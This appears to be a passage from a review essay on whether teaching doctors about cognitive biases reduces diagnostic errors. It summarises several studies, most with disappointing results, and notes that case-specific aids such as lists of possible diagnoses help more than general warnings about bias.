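If biases cause many misdiagnoses and doctors can learn to counter them, teaching should reduce errors. Ginsburg describes the research as mixed but tending to show a benefit on a variety of measures. But many courses have tested only whether doctors can name biases. Reilly and colleagues taught internal medicine residents about biases for a year, and the residents could then identify an average of 2.56 of the eight biases in a set of videos. The researchers did not test whether the residents made fewer misdiagnoses.

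Trials that measured diagnosis have mostly been disappointing. In two, medical students on emergency medicine placements learned to recognise specific biases but then made no fewer errors on written cases. A workshop for family medicine residents did not change their diagnostic accuracy or their supervisors' ratings of how well they recognised biases.

The main positive result comes from Malaysia, where Chew and colleagues taught final-year medical students about biases and gave them a checklist for examining their own thinking. *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* reports that these students did significantly better than a comparison group on five cases with built-in biases. But the groups had only 21 and 19 students, and the study was a quasi-experiment, so students were not assigned to groups at random. The taught students may have been better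 to begin with. They may also have expected a trap in every case, which would help less in a clinic, where most cases contain none.

There is little other research to compare with these results. *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias* (2023) found 13 studies of teaching intended to reduce bias. Five concerned cognitive bias, and the rest concerned prejudice towards groups of patients. Only one of the 13 was a randomised trial.

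Biases may still be important despite these failures. Knowing about a bias may not remove it, just as people still see an optical illusion after someone has explained it. A short course may also be too weak to change how doctors think.

Help with the content of a case has worked better than general warnings about bias. One experiment compared a checklist of questions about biases, such as whether the doctor had considered the flaws of heuristic thinking, with a list of 25 diagnoses that could explain the patient's condition. Only the list of diagnoses significantly improved accuracy. Norman can count this as evidence that lack of knowledge causes errors, since the list supplied medical facts. But the result fits availability equally well if the doctors already knew the diseases and had failed to think of them. Giving doctors a list of diagnoses is also close to what Redelmeier and colleagues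 recommended after their experiment with the longer list. Mamede's reflection exercise, in which doctors also go back over the findings, improved residents' diagnoses, and lessons in converting percentages into counts improved students' answers about test results.

In practice, a doctor must also recognise when to reconsider a diagnosis. Monteiro and colleagues had residents diagnose cases quickly and then choose which ones to reconsider. The residents had some sense of which diagnoses were wrong, since they had taken longer on those cases and were more likely to return to them. But they changed their diagnosis in only 8 per cent of the cases they had got wrong.
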